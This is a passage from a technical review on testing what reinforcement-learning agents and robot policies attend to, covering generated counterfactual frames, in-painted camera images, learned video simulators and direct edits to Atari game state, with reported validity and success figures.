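In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that shoots enemies and rescues divers. Olson and colleagues show an altered frame with two submarines, although the generator's training data contained no frames with two. They call the frame unrealistic and describe it as the generator's best prediction from its inputs. The second submarine probably appeared because the 16 numbers still indicated the old position while the new action probabilities suggested another, and a network trained to minimise pixel error can reduce its expected error by drawing both.

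Such a frame is hard to interpret as an explanation because it suggests that the agent would act differently if there were a second submarine, a situation that cannot occur in the game. This error is easy to spot because a submarine is large. Smaller errors are more worrying. Olson and colleagues report that shots in Space Invaders sometimes disappear, and they warn that losing small objects could matter more in games such as Pong, where the ball is the most important object and is only a few pixels wide.

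The second weakness is that the agent reads four frames but the generator draws only the latest one, so it can't show that a change in an object's direction would change the action. Anyone who wants to test the altered frame on the agent also has to supply three earlier frames, and many ways of choosing them produce a stack that could never occur in the game.

Olson and colleagues warn against judging a counterfactual frame by the probability the agent assigns to the desired action. That probability can be high on pictures that a person immediately recognises as fake, and on adversarial examples that differ imperceptibly from the original. The network produces a probability for any input, including frames the game could never draw, so a high probability isn't evidence that the frame is realistic.

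### Testing whether the action really changes

A realistic frame can also fail if the agent doesn't take the action given in the explanation. Huber and colleagues designed a simpler method and directly measured whether the agent took that action. Huber and André also worked on the saliency benchmark, and Olson is a co-author of this work.

Generative models treat each action as a category of image. Frames on which the agent goes left form one category and frames on which it goes right form another, so changing the action is like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background alone. They use StarGAN, an existing network for translating images between several categories. Its generator receives a frame and a target action, and a second network estimates whether the result looks like a real frame and which action the agent would take on it. The generator is also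 trained to translate the result back into the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The second network only learns to imitate the agent's choices, so a frame can satisfy it and still fail with the agent. After training, Huber and colleagues therefore give the generated frames to the real agent and count how often it takes the target action. This share is called validity. They tested both methods on three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and on Olson and colleagues' two Space Invaders agents:

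| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard reward (blue ghosts worth most) | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for staying alive | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 53% | 17% |

The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six. On Space Invaders, the older method did no better than the roughly 17% expected if the agent picked actions at random. The newer method is far better, but its frames still fail about half the time on the Pac-Man agents. Part of its advantage comes from cleaner training data. When Huber and colleagues skipped the steps that remove duplicate frames and balance the actions, validity for the first Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

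For all these figures, the researchers filled the agent's stack with four copies of the generated frame, so nothing on the screen appeared to move. Some failures and some successes may therefore come from the lack of motion rather than the picture.

If the frames in the earlier user study were typical, these results imply that the agent would usually not have taken the action participants were told it would take. Yet 90% of participants found the flawed agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, so people could learn from what never changed over ten examples. That helps people find an object the agent can't see, but it doesn't make any single frame a correct explanation of an action.

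### Understanding three Pac-Man agents

Huber and colleagues also set a harder task. Participants saw five frames from each of the three Pac-Man agents and picked up to two objects that mattered most to that agent's strategy. They got a point for each agent if they picked the right object and no wrong one, and choosing Pac-Man never counted as wrong. The average score was 0.80 out of 3 with no counterfactual frames, 1.18 with the older method's frames and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL's.

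The improvement from 0.80 to 1.65 was statistically significant, but the researchers excluded more people from some groups than from others. They recruited 30 people for each group and removed those who hadn't looked at the frames, gave nonsensical answers or rushed, which left 30, 28 and 23. Removing careless people mostly from one group may have raised its average.

The answer key is also open to question because it was based on the rewards. For example, the right answer for the agent rewarded for power pills was "power pills". But an agent doesn't necessarily track the object it was rewarded for, as the CoinRun agents showed. The study shows that the frames helped people work out what each agent was trained for, which is probably close to what it tracks but may not be the same.

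Better understanding didn't help people choose an agent. When asked which one they would want to play for them, either to score points or to survive longer, the three groups did about equally well. The generated frames didn't make participants more satisfied either. On a five-point scale, people with no counterfactual frames rated their satisfaction at 3.77 in the first task, compared with 3.20 for those who saw the older method's frames. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's frames were no more satisfied than those who saw none. Some participants complained about visual artefacts.

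### Checking a generated state against the rules

Validity measures whether the agent responds as intended, and human ratings measure whether a picture looks right. Huber and colleagues also report the share of pixel values that stay the same, which was 73% for their method and 33% for the older one on the first Pac-Man agent. But a frame with two submarines could score well on both validity and unchanged pixels, because neither measures whether the frame follows the game's rules.

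In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested whether counterfactuals obeyed some of the rules of a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The agent receives 38 numbers instead of an image, so they adapted GANterfactual-RL to generate numbers. They counted a counterfactual as plausible if it met three conditions, such as no station holding more bikes than it has room for. The generative method met the conditions in 82% of cases, compared with 100% for three other methods that search the simulator for states reachable through some sequence of actions.

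The searches succeed because they choose only among states that the simulator produces. They take about 35 to 191 seconds per explanation on average, while the trained generator takes less than a thousandth of a second. The 82% doesn't carry over directly to Atari images. If anything, it may overstate how often the generator produces possible states, since a state can satisfy three simple conditions and still be impossible for other reasons.

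### Searching for an agent's weaknesses

A generative model can also produce revealing frames without starting from a real one. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) train a generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's play. They then search the generator's latent codes for frames that make the agent's output meet a chosen target. One target is a low estimated value for even the best action, which should produce frames where the agent predicts a poor outcome. Another is a large gap between the estimated values of the best and worst actions, which should produce frames where the choice of action matters a lot.

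Having the agent play an entire game through redrawn frames tests whether the generator keeps what the agent needs. In Pong, the agent scored 14 on real frames but −8 on frames from an ordinary autoencoder, which mostly left out the ball. When training gave more weight to the pixels that the agent's output was sensitive to, the score rose to 4. When training also required the agent's outputs to be the same on the original and redrawn frames, the score returned to 14. This test is more demanding than checking whether a frame looks realistic, but the full method didn't pass it in every game. In Q*bert, the agent scored 64 on real frames and only 31 on redrawn ones. The test also uses redrawn versions of real frames, so it is weaker evidence about the new frames that the search produces.

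In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which the agent gave each action a high value. Many of the frames showed the submarine nearly out of oxygen. That makes sense for "up", because the submarine has to surface for air, but low oxygen was also common in the frames for every other action. The researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface when oxygen was low. When they let it play normally, it mostly died of suffocation rather than by hitting enemies.

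They did something similar with an agent that drove a simulated car and had been trained where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. None of the generated frames in which the agent expected a bad outcome showed the car about to hit anyone, which suggested that the agent didn't recognise the danger. The frames alone could not establish this, because the generator had presumably been trained on few near-collisions too and may have been unable to draw one. The researchers therefore put the agent in a version of the simulator where people walked into the road looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

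In both cases, researchers suspected a flaw from the generated frames and found the evidence for it in ordinary play in the simulator. An unrealistic frame does less harm when used this way, because at worst someone looks for a flaw that isn't there. Rupprecht and colleagues report neither a validity rate nor a user study, so it isn't known how often that happens.

### Few successors so far

Little research has been done on counterfactual frames. In 2023, Huber and colleagues knew of only one earlier method, by Olson and colleagues, that generated them for agents with visual input. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers rarely applied counterfactual explanations of any kind to reinforcement learning. They argue that a definition borrowed from image classifiers doesn't fit well, because an agent makes a sequence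 of decisions in pursuit of goals. Saulières, who surveyed papers published up to 2024, repeats their judgement that such methods are under-represented. One such method, *SAFE-RL* (2024), combines counterfactual explanations with saliency. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the research as limited compared with work on classifiers.

Image generation has moved on to diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists several systems that already used diffusion models to explain image classifiers. These models would probably produce fewer artefacts, but they can still draw a situation that the rules forbid.

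*Look Back* (2026) uses a diffusion model to predict what the browser game Chrome Dino would have shown after a different action, keeping the random events from the original play. The methods above instead change the frame so that the agent will choose another action. *Look Back* uses its predictions to train agents, so it doesn't test which parts of a frame an agent responds to. A model of this kind is a learned simulator and may not follow the game's rules.

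## Can painted-in objects and learned simulators replace edits to the real scene?

Robots and cars have no game memory for a researcher to rewrite. The closest equivalent to a state edit is to change the scene physically, for example by taking a cup off the table or having someone step into the road. This is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often edit the camera image instead. For a few robots, they have also made the same change in the real scene, which shows how well tests on edited images predict what the robot does there.

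### Painting an object in or out

To remove an object from an image, a researcher runs a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. An in-painting model then fills the object's region with plausible background. To insert an object, the researcher describes it in words and an image generator draws it into the scene. In both cases, the researcher runs the robot's policy on the original and edited images and compares the actions.

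An edited image can look convincing and still contain errors that affect the policy. If the marked region is too tight, a rim of the old object remains around the patch. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, enlarged the region slightly before filling it, choosing the amount by trial and error. An object's shadow usually falls outside the region, so it can remain after the object is removed.

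Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, report that when they changed the lighting in an image, the shadows didn't change as they would under real lamps. They specified the size of an added candle only in words ("roughly the same size as the objects" on the mat), so its scale could be wrong. They also edited the images from the robot's overhead and wrist cameras separately, and the added object's geometry differed between the two views in a way no real object could produce.

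### Removing road users from driving video

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, removed road users from video frames to find out which one causes a driver to stop. They trained a network on recordings of human driving to predict "go" or "stop" from three frames covering about a second, where "stop" includes giving way and steering around something. When the network predicted "stop", they removed each vehicle or pedestrian from all three frames, one at a time, and ran the network again. They identified the cause as the object whose removal gave the highest score for "go".

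To remove a pedestrian, the researchers mask the part of the image showing the pedestrian and delete the pedestrian from a separate list of objects that the network uses. The network's partial convolutions, which are layers designed for in-painting, ignore the masked pixels and compute features from the pixels around them, without producing a finished picture.

They also removed objects during training. If the driver kept going, they removed a random road user and kept the label "go", assuming the driver would still have gone without it. They couldn't do the same for "stop", because a driver waiting behind another car at a red light would still have to wait if that car vanished. Training with removals improved the full model in all four kinds of scene, for example from 18.9% to 27.0% for crossing pedestrians. Some of the improvement may come from the network getting used to masked frames.

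The figures below show how often each method picked the object that human annotators had marked as the reason for stopping, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the outlines must match. The middle column gives results for an earlier method, rebuilt by Li and colleagues, that uses the network's attention to shortlist objects and then masks each one in the image.

| Scene | Random choice | Attention, then masking | Li and colleagues |
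|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 15.1% | 41.9% | 43.0% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1% | 21.5% | 27.0% |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4% | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| Congestion | 5.5% | 62.7% | 81.0% |

The annotators explained why the human driver stopped, which may not be why the network predicts "stop". A wrong answer could mean that the edit failed, or that the edit worked and the network relies on something the driver didn't.

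In one scene, Li and colleagues removed the same pedestrians in two ways and reached different conclusions about the same network. Several pedestrians were crossing together, and masking any one of them gave a high score for "go", although the others were still in the road. The researchers suspected that masking one person also weakened the network's features for the people nearby, because the effect of a mask spreads in deeper layers. They then painted the pedestrians out by hand, one at a time, and ran the network without masking. The "go" scores fell, as they should, so the researchers could tell that the masking was at fault.

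*DROID* (2021) extends this work with a substantially redesigned driver model but keeps the method of inferring causes. In the 2020 study, the network never controls a car. Its "go" output applies to recorded video, so the method can't show what the driver would have done next on an emptier road.

### Painting out a robot's distractions

Hancock and colleagues used edited images to control a physical robot arm. They tested Octo and OpenVLA, two vision-language-action models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output arm movements. Both had learned by imitating demonstrations.

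For the instruction to put a carrot on a yellow plate, their method, BYOVLA, works as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o looks at the first image and lists the objects that don't matter for the task.
2. A segmentation model finds their pixels.
3. The method blurs one object and measures how far the planned movement of the gripper changes, averaged over several samples because Octo's output is partly random.
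4. If the change is at least 2 millimetres, an in-painting model removes the object from the images that the policy receives. Otherwise the object stays.

The method tests background regions with noise, because blurring them had too little effect. It then recolours a region until the policy is no longer sensitive to it. Tests on images of 60 other scenes had suggested a threshold of 5 millimetres, but the researchers lowered it to 2 after a few trials in their own toy kitchen.

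Octo succeeded in 67% of trials in a kitchen without distractions. Adding an orange, a blue towel, a knife, a green cup and a doughnut lowered its success rate by 40% (apparently percentage points). With BYOVLA, the success rate returned to its original level. It did not recover fully when the researchers painted out every irrelevant object, including those that Octo was not sensitive to. In one illustrated trial, painting out the towel, orange and doughnut led to success, but painting out the knife and cup as well led to failure.

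This result shows that painting an object out doesn't always have the same effect as removing it, because the researchers had tested the kitchen with the objects physically gone. They think the in-painting itself probably caused the failures. Octo's training data included cluttered scenes, so a real knife may have been closer to that data than the patch that replaced the knife.

OpenVLA's results don't show the same drawback. It succeeded every time in the clean kitchen and 60% of the time with distractions. Selective and full removal each regained 20 to 25 percentage points. GPT-4o often overlooked the pot lids on the stove, so "full" removal left some objects in place. The researchers ran 30 trials per method for Octo with distracting objects and 15 for most other comparisons, too few to detect small differences.

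BYOVLA can keep an edit in place for a whole run because the distractions don't move. It fills the same region in every frame, whereas an edit that shows a false ball in Pong has to work out where that ball would go next. A cup removed from the image is still on the real counter, though, and the arm could knock it over. Hancock and colleagues avoided this by placing the distractions where they didn't affect the path the arm needed to take.

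### Predicting failure from an edited photograph

Majumdar and colleagues directly tested whether edited images predict the effect of physical changes. They trained two policies to grasp objects by imitating more than 3,000 demonstrations, which a motion-planning program had generated. Under ordinary conditions each policy succeeded about 65% of the time. The researchers then made twelve changes, both in images and in the laboratory:

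- red, green or blue lighting
- a red, green or blue table surface
- a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle
- a person near the table
- a different table height

They ran more than 500 physical trials, with at least 20 for each change and policy.

Their method, RoboART, doesn't compare actions. It edits 100 opening images for each change, and a vision-language model picks the best of four attempts at each edit or rejects them all. The policy processes each edited image, and the method measures how far the resulting internal features are from those of ordinary images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the image as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is

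predicted success = 1 − share of images flagged

The researchers set the threshold so that this formula is approximately right for ordinary images. At a success rate of 65%, that means flagging about 35% of them. If the same threshold then flags 80 of the 100 images with blue light (an invented number), the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%. A flag means that the image is unfamiliar to the policy, but doesn't show what the policy would do differently.

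RoboART's predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. It ranked the changes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. It also correctly predicted that a different table height would do much more harm than a person standing nearby. In the real tests, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. The real rates are uncertain, since a rate of 50% measured over 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 points.

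The researchers repeated the predictions with real photographs of the changed scenes to find out how much of the error came from the editing. The gaps were 20 and 21 points, no smaller than with edited images. This suggests that much of the error comes from using unfamiliarity to predict failure. It doesn't prove that the edits were as good as photographs, because the researchers had only about 20 photographs per change, against 100 edited images.

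Some edits also differed from the physical changes they represented. Under the editing instructions, an added bin or candle was not allowed to cover anything on the mat, but the physical ones partly hid other objects. The researchers imitated a change in table height by zooming in on the table. RoboART can't detect the effect of a change that doesn't show in the image, such as making an object heavier.

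### Letting a video model continue the scene

RoboART edits only the first image of each run, so it can't show what happens once the arm moves. A learned simulator (often called a world model) can continue from the edited image. It is a network trained to predict the next frames from the current image and the robot's planned movements. The policy chooses its next movements from the predicted frames, the simulator predicts the frames that follow, and so on. A toy painted into the first frame can therefore appear in later frames, and the simulated gripper can push it.

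Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to simulate a two-armed robot with four cameras. They used it to compare eight versions of a policy trained on demonstrations by human operators, and checked the results against more than 1,600 physical trials. In ordinary scenes, the simulator's success rates ranked the versions accurately.

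For five of the versions, the researchers also edited the opening image from the overhead camera in four ways, adding a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. A second video model then generated the matching views from the other three cameras. This addresses the inconsistency between separately edited views, but a network generates more of the scene. The researchers also rebuilt each edited scene with real objects as closely as they could.

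For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new object to pick up the most. Physical trials confirmed this order. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, although it covers only a handful of conditions. A measure of ranking errors was low, at 0.06. It finds, for each condition, the largest difference in real success between that condition and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across conditions.

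The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so they were more reliable for ranking conditions than for estimating how often the robot would succeed. Comparing policies was hardest with unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly.

The generated videos also suggested a reason for the failures. In them, when the robot was instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it moved towards a banana, which was more familiar. A rollout can reveal this kind of mistaken target, which an anomaly score for the first image can't do. But this explanation comes from generated videos, and a low success rate in the physical trials doesn't show that the robot failed there for the same reason.

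In two other simulated cases, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand, and a robot told to close a laptop shut it on a pair of scissors. Both behaviours occurred again when the researchers physically rebuilt the scenes with props. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the simulator predicts unsafe behaviour that wouldn't occur in the real scene.

### When the simulator gets the physics wrong

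Video models rely only on learned regularities, unlike hand-written game simulators, so there is no guarantee that an object will keep its shape, respond correctly to contact or move plausibly. Choromanski and colleagues show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. They report that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and their runs last only eight seconds. If a simulated robot drops a cup, the policy may have chosen a bad grip, or the simulator may have simulated a good one incorrectly.

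Learned simulators err in different directions, so researchers can't apply one standard correction. Choromanski and colleagues' simulator underestimated success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested two simulators that both made tasks easier than in reality, though with only five physical runs for each pairing of task and policy. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) also found that several other models often overestimated success, while its own came closer to the physical results. *WorldEval* (2025) had more encouraging results, with a strong correlation between simulated and physical outcomes even on a task with an unseen object and instruction.

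*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that one simulator tended to underestimate the value of familiar actions and overestimate the value of unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for testing edits, because an edited scene may well lead a policy to take unfamiliar actions. The simulator reproduced arm movements well but had trouble simulating realistic contact between objects.

Average success rates can also hide errors in individual runs. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared an earlier model, Ctrl-World, with a hand-written robot simulator over 240 runs. Ctrl-World's overall success rate was only 5.42 percentage points too high, but it predicted success in 26 runs that failed, and only 76.15% of its predicted successes were correct. The small overall difference implies that it also predicted failure in about 13 runs that succeeded, which offset half of the false successes in the average.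 This offsetting doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what a policy did after one particular edit, because that depends on the individual prediction being correct.

Majumdar and colleagues and Choromanski and colleagues ran the two large physical comparisons on policies trained by imitation, so the results may not carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to refine a robot policy inside a learned simulator, sometimes starting from images of new scenes. Such training could teach a policy to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and testing it in the same simulator might not reveal this.

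### Changing the action instead of an object

*Look Back*, the Chrome Dino model, addresses a different weakness of learned simulators, which is that rerunning one can produce different random events. The game's cacti and birds appear at random. If the player's dinosaur stood still and a researcher wants to know what would have happened if it had jumped, an ordinary learned simulator may generate different obstacles, which mixes the effect of the jump with the effect of the new obstacles.

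The diffusion model in *Look Back* generates each next frame from the current frame x, the action a and random noise u:

next frame = f(x, a, u)

The method first runs the generation process backwards to find the noise that, given the original frame and action, reproduces the observed next frame. It then runs the model forwards with the same noise but changes the action to "jump". The obstacles should stay where they were while the dinosaur leaves the ground. The pixel error in the obstacles was 2.34 with this method and 9.57 with the ordinary simulator.

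Across fifteen training runs, agents trained by reinforcement learning on these predictions collided with 3.77% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.89% for agents trained similarly in the ordinary simulator. The ordinary simulator's results varied so much between runs that a few bad runs may account for much of the difference.

A test of what an agent tracks needs to change something in the game, such as a cactus, rather than the agent's action. The formula allows a different starting frame with the same noise, and the method relies on this once the new play diverges from the original. But someone who wanted to remove a cactus would still have to produce a correct frame without it. The recovered noise is also limited to what the original events reveal, so it can't be used to determine how a gamble that nobody took would have turned out.

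Shen, Maksutova and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion*, turn a video into a structured text description of its objects and their relationships. They edit the description, for example by removing an object, and a diffusion model generates a new video from it. Like a simulator's state, the description lists objects separately, so a researcher can change one without repainting pixels. But no fixed rules ensure that the remaining objects move correctly in the video the diffusion model generates.

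## How is a game's underlying state edited, and when does that mislead?

Editing the state of a hand-written game avoids the errors that a learned simulator can make in predicting what happens next. The edit can still mislead if the game discards the new value or if the edit changes more than the researcher intended.

### Pausing a game and rewriting its variables

Toybox, Tosch and colleagues' rewrite of three Atari games, keeps each game's variables in two records. State holds whatever can change between frames, such as the ball's position in Breakout. Config holds what normally stays the same for a whole game, such as the rule that enemies follow in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. To make an edit, the researcher pauses the game, exports one record, changes one or more fields and writes it back. The game then draws the next frame from the new values.

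The code for an experiment can be short. In one Amidar test, a script empties the list of enemies, adds five new ones that chase the player, and runs 30 trials. Each of Tosch and colleagues' experiments took fewer than 200 lines, not counting the code that loads the agent. Speed also matters, since most questions need many rollouts. On a laptop, Toybox's Breakout ran at about 230,000 frames a second, compared with 52,000 for the emulated original. (Both were far slower through the Python interface that most researchers use.)

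Editing State and editing Config are different kinds of test. An edit to State, such as moving the ball, puts the agent in a different position in the game it trained on. An edit to Config, such as giving the enemies a new rule, can change every later step of the game. The agent may then do badly because it can't predict what the enemies will do, even if it pays close attention to where they are.

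### Writing into the original game's memory

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered the original games by editing the console's memory. They didn't have the source code, so they used maps showing which memory cells hold each object's properties. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Another group of cells controls how the cars move, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive at the same speed.

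HackAtari makes some changes once, when a game starts, such as loading a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Other changes, such as making the Pong opponent stand still after returning the ball, require overwriting the same memory cells at every step, because the game keeps computing its own values for them. This constant overwriting has the same effect as a new rule, even though the game's program hasn't changed.

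A memory cell can also be a copy that the game never reads. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but the game ignores a new value in cell 50 and replaces it at the next step. A researcher who had found only cell 50 might see no change in the agent's play and conclude that the agent ignores the opponent. To avoid this mistake, researchers can let the game run for several frames after the edit, before testing any agent, and confirm that the picture and the variable's later values reflect the change.

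Researchers can avoid this problem if they have readable source code. JAXtari, the recent rewrite by Delfosse and colleagues, lets them change a game's rules, dynamics and appearance in the code, without searching for memory cells. But a rewritten game may differ from the original.

### How close the rewritten game is to the original

Tosch and colleagues had no source code to copy and few descriptions of the rules, and those descriptions contain mistakes. The Atari manual for Breakout, for example, mentions a row of bricks that isn't in the game. When they played the same sequence of actions in the original and in their version, the frames were similar but not identical. In some of the original's Amidar frames, an enemy seems to be missing because the console could draw only some of the moving objects in each frame.

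They compared the scores of agents trained in each version rather than asking people whether the games were alike, because people and networks notice different things. Networks can cope with noise that confuses people but can't solve some problems that people can. For each version of a game, they trained 30 agents, using three algorithms with ten random seeds each, and had every agent play 30 games. The scores were similar in both versions, and the agents ranked in roughly the same order. The scores for Space Invaders could not be compared because Toybox has only its first level.

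Similar scores suggest that the two versions are about equally hard to learn. They don't show that an agent trained on the original would play the same way in Toybox, because each agent played only the version it trained on. Before extending a Toybox result to an agent trained on the original, a researcher should check that the agent still plays normally in Toybox, or make the same edit in the original's memory and see whether the result holds.

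### Seventy-two launch angles in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. An agent could do well by memorising what to do after each of the usual launches. To test for this, Tosch and colleagues changed the ball's launch angle in steps of 5° around the full circle, which gave 72 starting states. The agent had seen only some of these angles during its 50 million training steps. The researchers recorded its scores in games with one life and a four-minute limit.

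The agent's scores varied a lot, but it coped with most angles, which counts against the idea that it had only memorised responses to familiar launches. However, the test mainly changes the ball's path before the agent first hits it. After that, the ball's angle depends partly on where it hits the paddle, so it may soon follow a familiar path again.

In Breakout, the agent scored nothing when the ball started out moving horizontally, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounced between the side walls forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle. No player could have scored from that state, but a researcher who saw only the scores might have reported a weakness in the agent. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking whether scoring is possible from each edited state and excluding the states where it isn't.

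Vertical launches produced a more interesting failure. The agent sometimes kept the ball in the middle of the board, hit it with the exact centre of the paddle every time, and made no progress. The score in such a game is low even though the paddle is always in the right place to return the ball. If the question is whether the agent tracks the ball, the researcher needs to record the positions of the ball and paddle as well as the score. (Tosch and colleagues also removed bricks to test whether agents aim for tunnels in the wall.)

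### Amidar enemies that jump back

In Amidar, the player covers the segments of a grid while avoiding enemies that patrol it. An obvious way to test whether an agent avoids enemies is to put one near the agent and watch what it does.

This doesn't work with the original enemies. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the game that the enemies move in fixed loops and probably read their positions from a lookup table. An enemy's next position then depends only on its place in the table. If a researcher moves an enemy next to the player, it appears there briefly, then "teleports" to the next position in its loop. As with cell 50 in Pong, the researcher has edited a value that the game doesn't use to compute the next value.

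The remedy was to replace the table with rules under which an enemy's next move depends on where it is now. The researchers compared four rules:

- **Lookup table:** the enemies follow fixed loops, as they did in training.
- **Amidar movement:** each enemy moves diagonally and reverses direction vertically or horizontally at the edges of the board. This is how people commonly believe the original enemies move.
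- **Random:** each enemy picks a random direction at every junction.
- **Chasing:** each enemy wanders until the player is in its line of sight and then heads for the player.

In the ordinary starting position the enemies are far away, so the agent made progress early in the game under every rule. Later the enemies closed in and the agent had fewer chances to score. The points it scored early are weak evidence that it avoids enemies, because it hadn't yet met any.

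For a more direct test, Tosch and colleagues started all the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well and seemed to have learned to escape from enemies. But when the researchers looked at how it played, they found that at the start of the game it was using up its jumps, which let the player get past enemies.

They then reran the ordinary and crowded starts without jumps. From the ordinary start, the agent did about as well as before. From the crowded start, it died quickly under every rule except the lookup table. That exception makes sense if the enemies went straight back to their usual loops under the lookup table, because the agent would then have hardly been crowded.

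Tosch and colleagues conclude that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. The test without jumps rules out the idea that the agent could escape the crowd by moving well. But the experiment doesn't show how long a good player would survive among several nearby enemies without jumping. An agent trained against the chasing enemies could provide that comparison.

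It's also unclear whether the agent jumped in response to nearby enemies or opens every game by jumping. A researcher could check by comparing how often it jumps at the start when enemies are near and when they are far away. If the rates are the same, its success in the crowded game was luck and doesn't show whether it tracks enemies.

### Moving the player changes many things at once

An edit can also move the player next to an enemy instead of moving the enemies. Atrey and colleagues use this kind of edit, "teleporting" the agent to a new position, as their example of a fat-hand intervention. The term, from research on causal models, means an edit that is meant to change one thing but also changes other things that matter, as if a fat hand had pressed several keys at once.

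Suppose that the player is at position 4 on a line of the Amidar grid, an enemy is at 10 and the nearest uncovered segment is at 2. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent reacts to the enemy's distance could make several different edits (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | Player's position | Distance to enemy | Distance to uncovered segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Move the player to 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
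| Move the enemy to 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Move the player to 8 and the enemy to 14 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent turns left after the researcher moves only the player, it could be fleeing from the enemy, heading for the uncovered segment, or doing what it always does at position 8. Moving only the enemy leaves the player's position and its distance to the segment unchanged. Moving the player and the enemy together keeps the distance between them the same. If the agent turns left when the researcher moves only the enemy but not when the researcher moves both, the distance between the player and the enemy is the best explanation.

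Even moving the enemy changes both its distance from the player and its position on the board. Changing the distance always requires moving at least one of the two objects. The usual remedy is to repeat the test from many positions, so that no single position can account for the result.

Atrey and colleagues contrast fat-hand interventions with edits that preserve the relevant relations, such as reflecting the whole scene across a line of symmetry. Reflection changes many variables but keeps the distances between objects the same. If a claim about the agent depends only on those distances, the agent's behavior should be mirrored too. If it isn't, that is evidence against the claim. Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving the player is a poor test of whether the agent reacts to an enemy, but a reasonable test of whether it can play from different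 parts of the board.

### Removing the shields in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from the aliens' shots under three shields. An agent that uses them for cover should spend more time under the remaining shield if the other two disappear. Tosch and colleagues ran games with each shield alone, with all three, and with none. They recorded the agent's score and how many steps it spent at each horizontal position.

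The agent's preferred positions didn't appear to change in any of the tests, so there was no sign that it was seeking cover. Recording its position was essential because the score can't show where the agent went.

However, Tosch and colleagues call their version of the game fairly uninteresting. Even random actions do quite well, and changing how the enemies behave made no difference to the agent. If being exposed rarely hurts the player, an agent has little reason to learn to hide. The null result shows that this agent didn't use the shields for cover, but an agent trained in a harsher game might.

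In the original game, removing the shields did affect scores. In the HackAtari experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, the average score of agents trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 724 to 496 without the shields. New agents trained without shields scored 1,181, so removing them hadn't made it harder to score. It may even have made it easier, because the shields can block the player's own shots. The lower score alone doesn't show whether the original agents relied on the shields for protection or the missing shapes on the screen disrupted their play.

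Moving the shields slightly is more informative, because the player still has cover. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, shifted them by one pixel or three. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 after a one-pixel shift and to 475 after a three-pixel shift. PPO scored 1,406 with no shift, 1,533 after one pixel and 1,158 after three. A loss of cover can hardly explain DQN's collapse, so its play must depend on the exact position or appearance of the shields. PPO was much less sensitive, so a result for one kind of agent may not hold for another.

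### Simpler games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues made similar edits across 17 Atari games. They list 32 variations, though they also give the number as 30 in their text. HackAtari contained more than 224 variations by then. The
edits change colours, layouts or the way objects move, and most are meant to make the game easier or keep its difficulty about the same. A low score on a harder game might only mean that the game is harder, so the researchers reasoned that a lower score on an easier game would be better evidence of a flaw in what the agent had learned.

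They tested six kinds of agent that play from images, as well as several that receive information about objects instead of ordinary frames. Most had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and each played 30 episodes of every version. To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers computed

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

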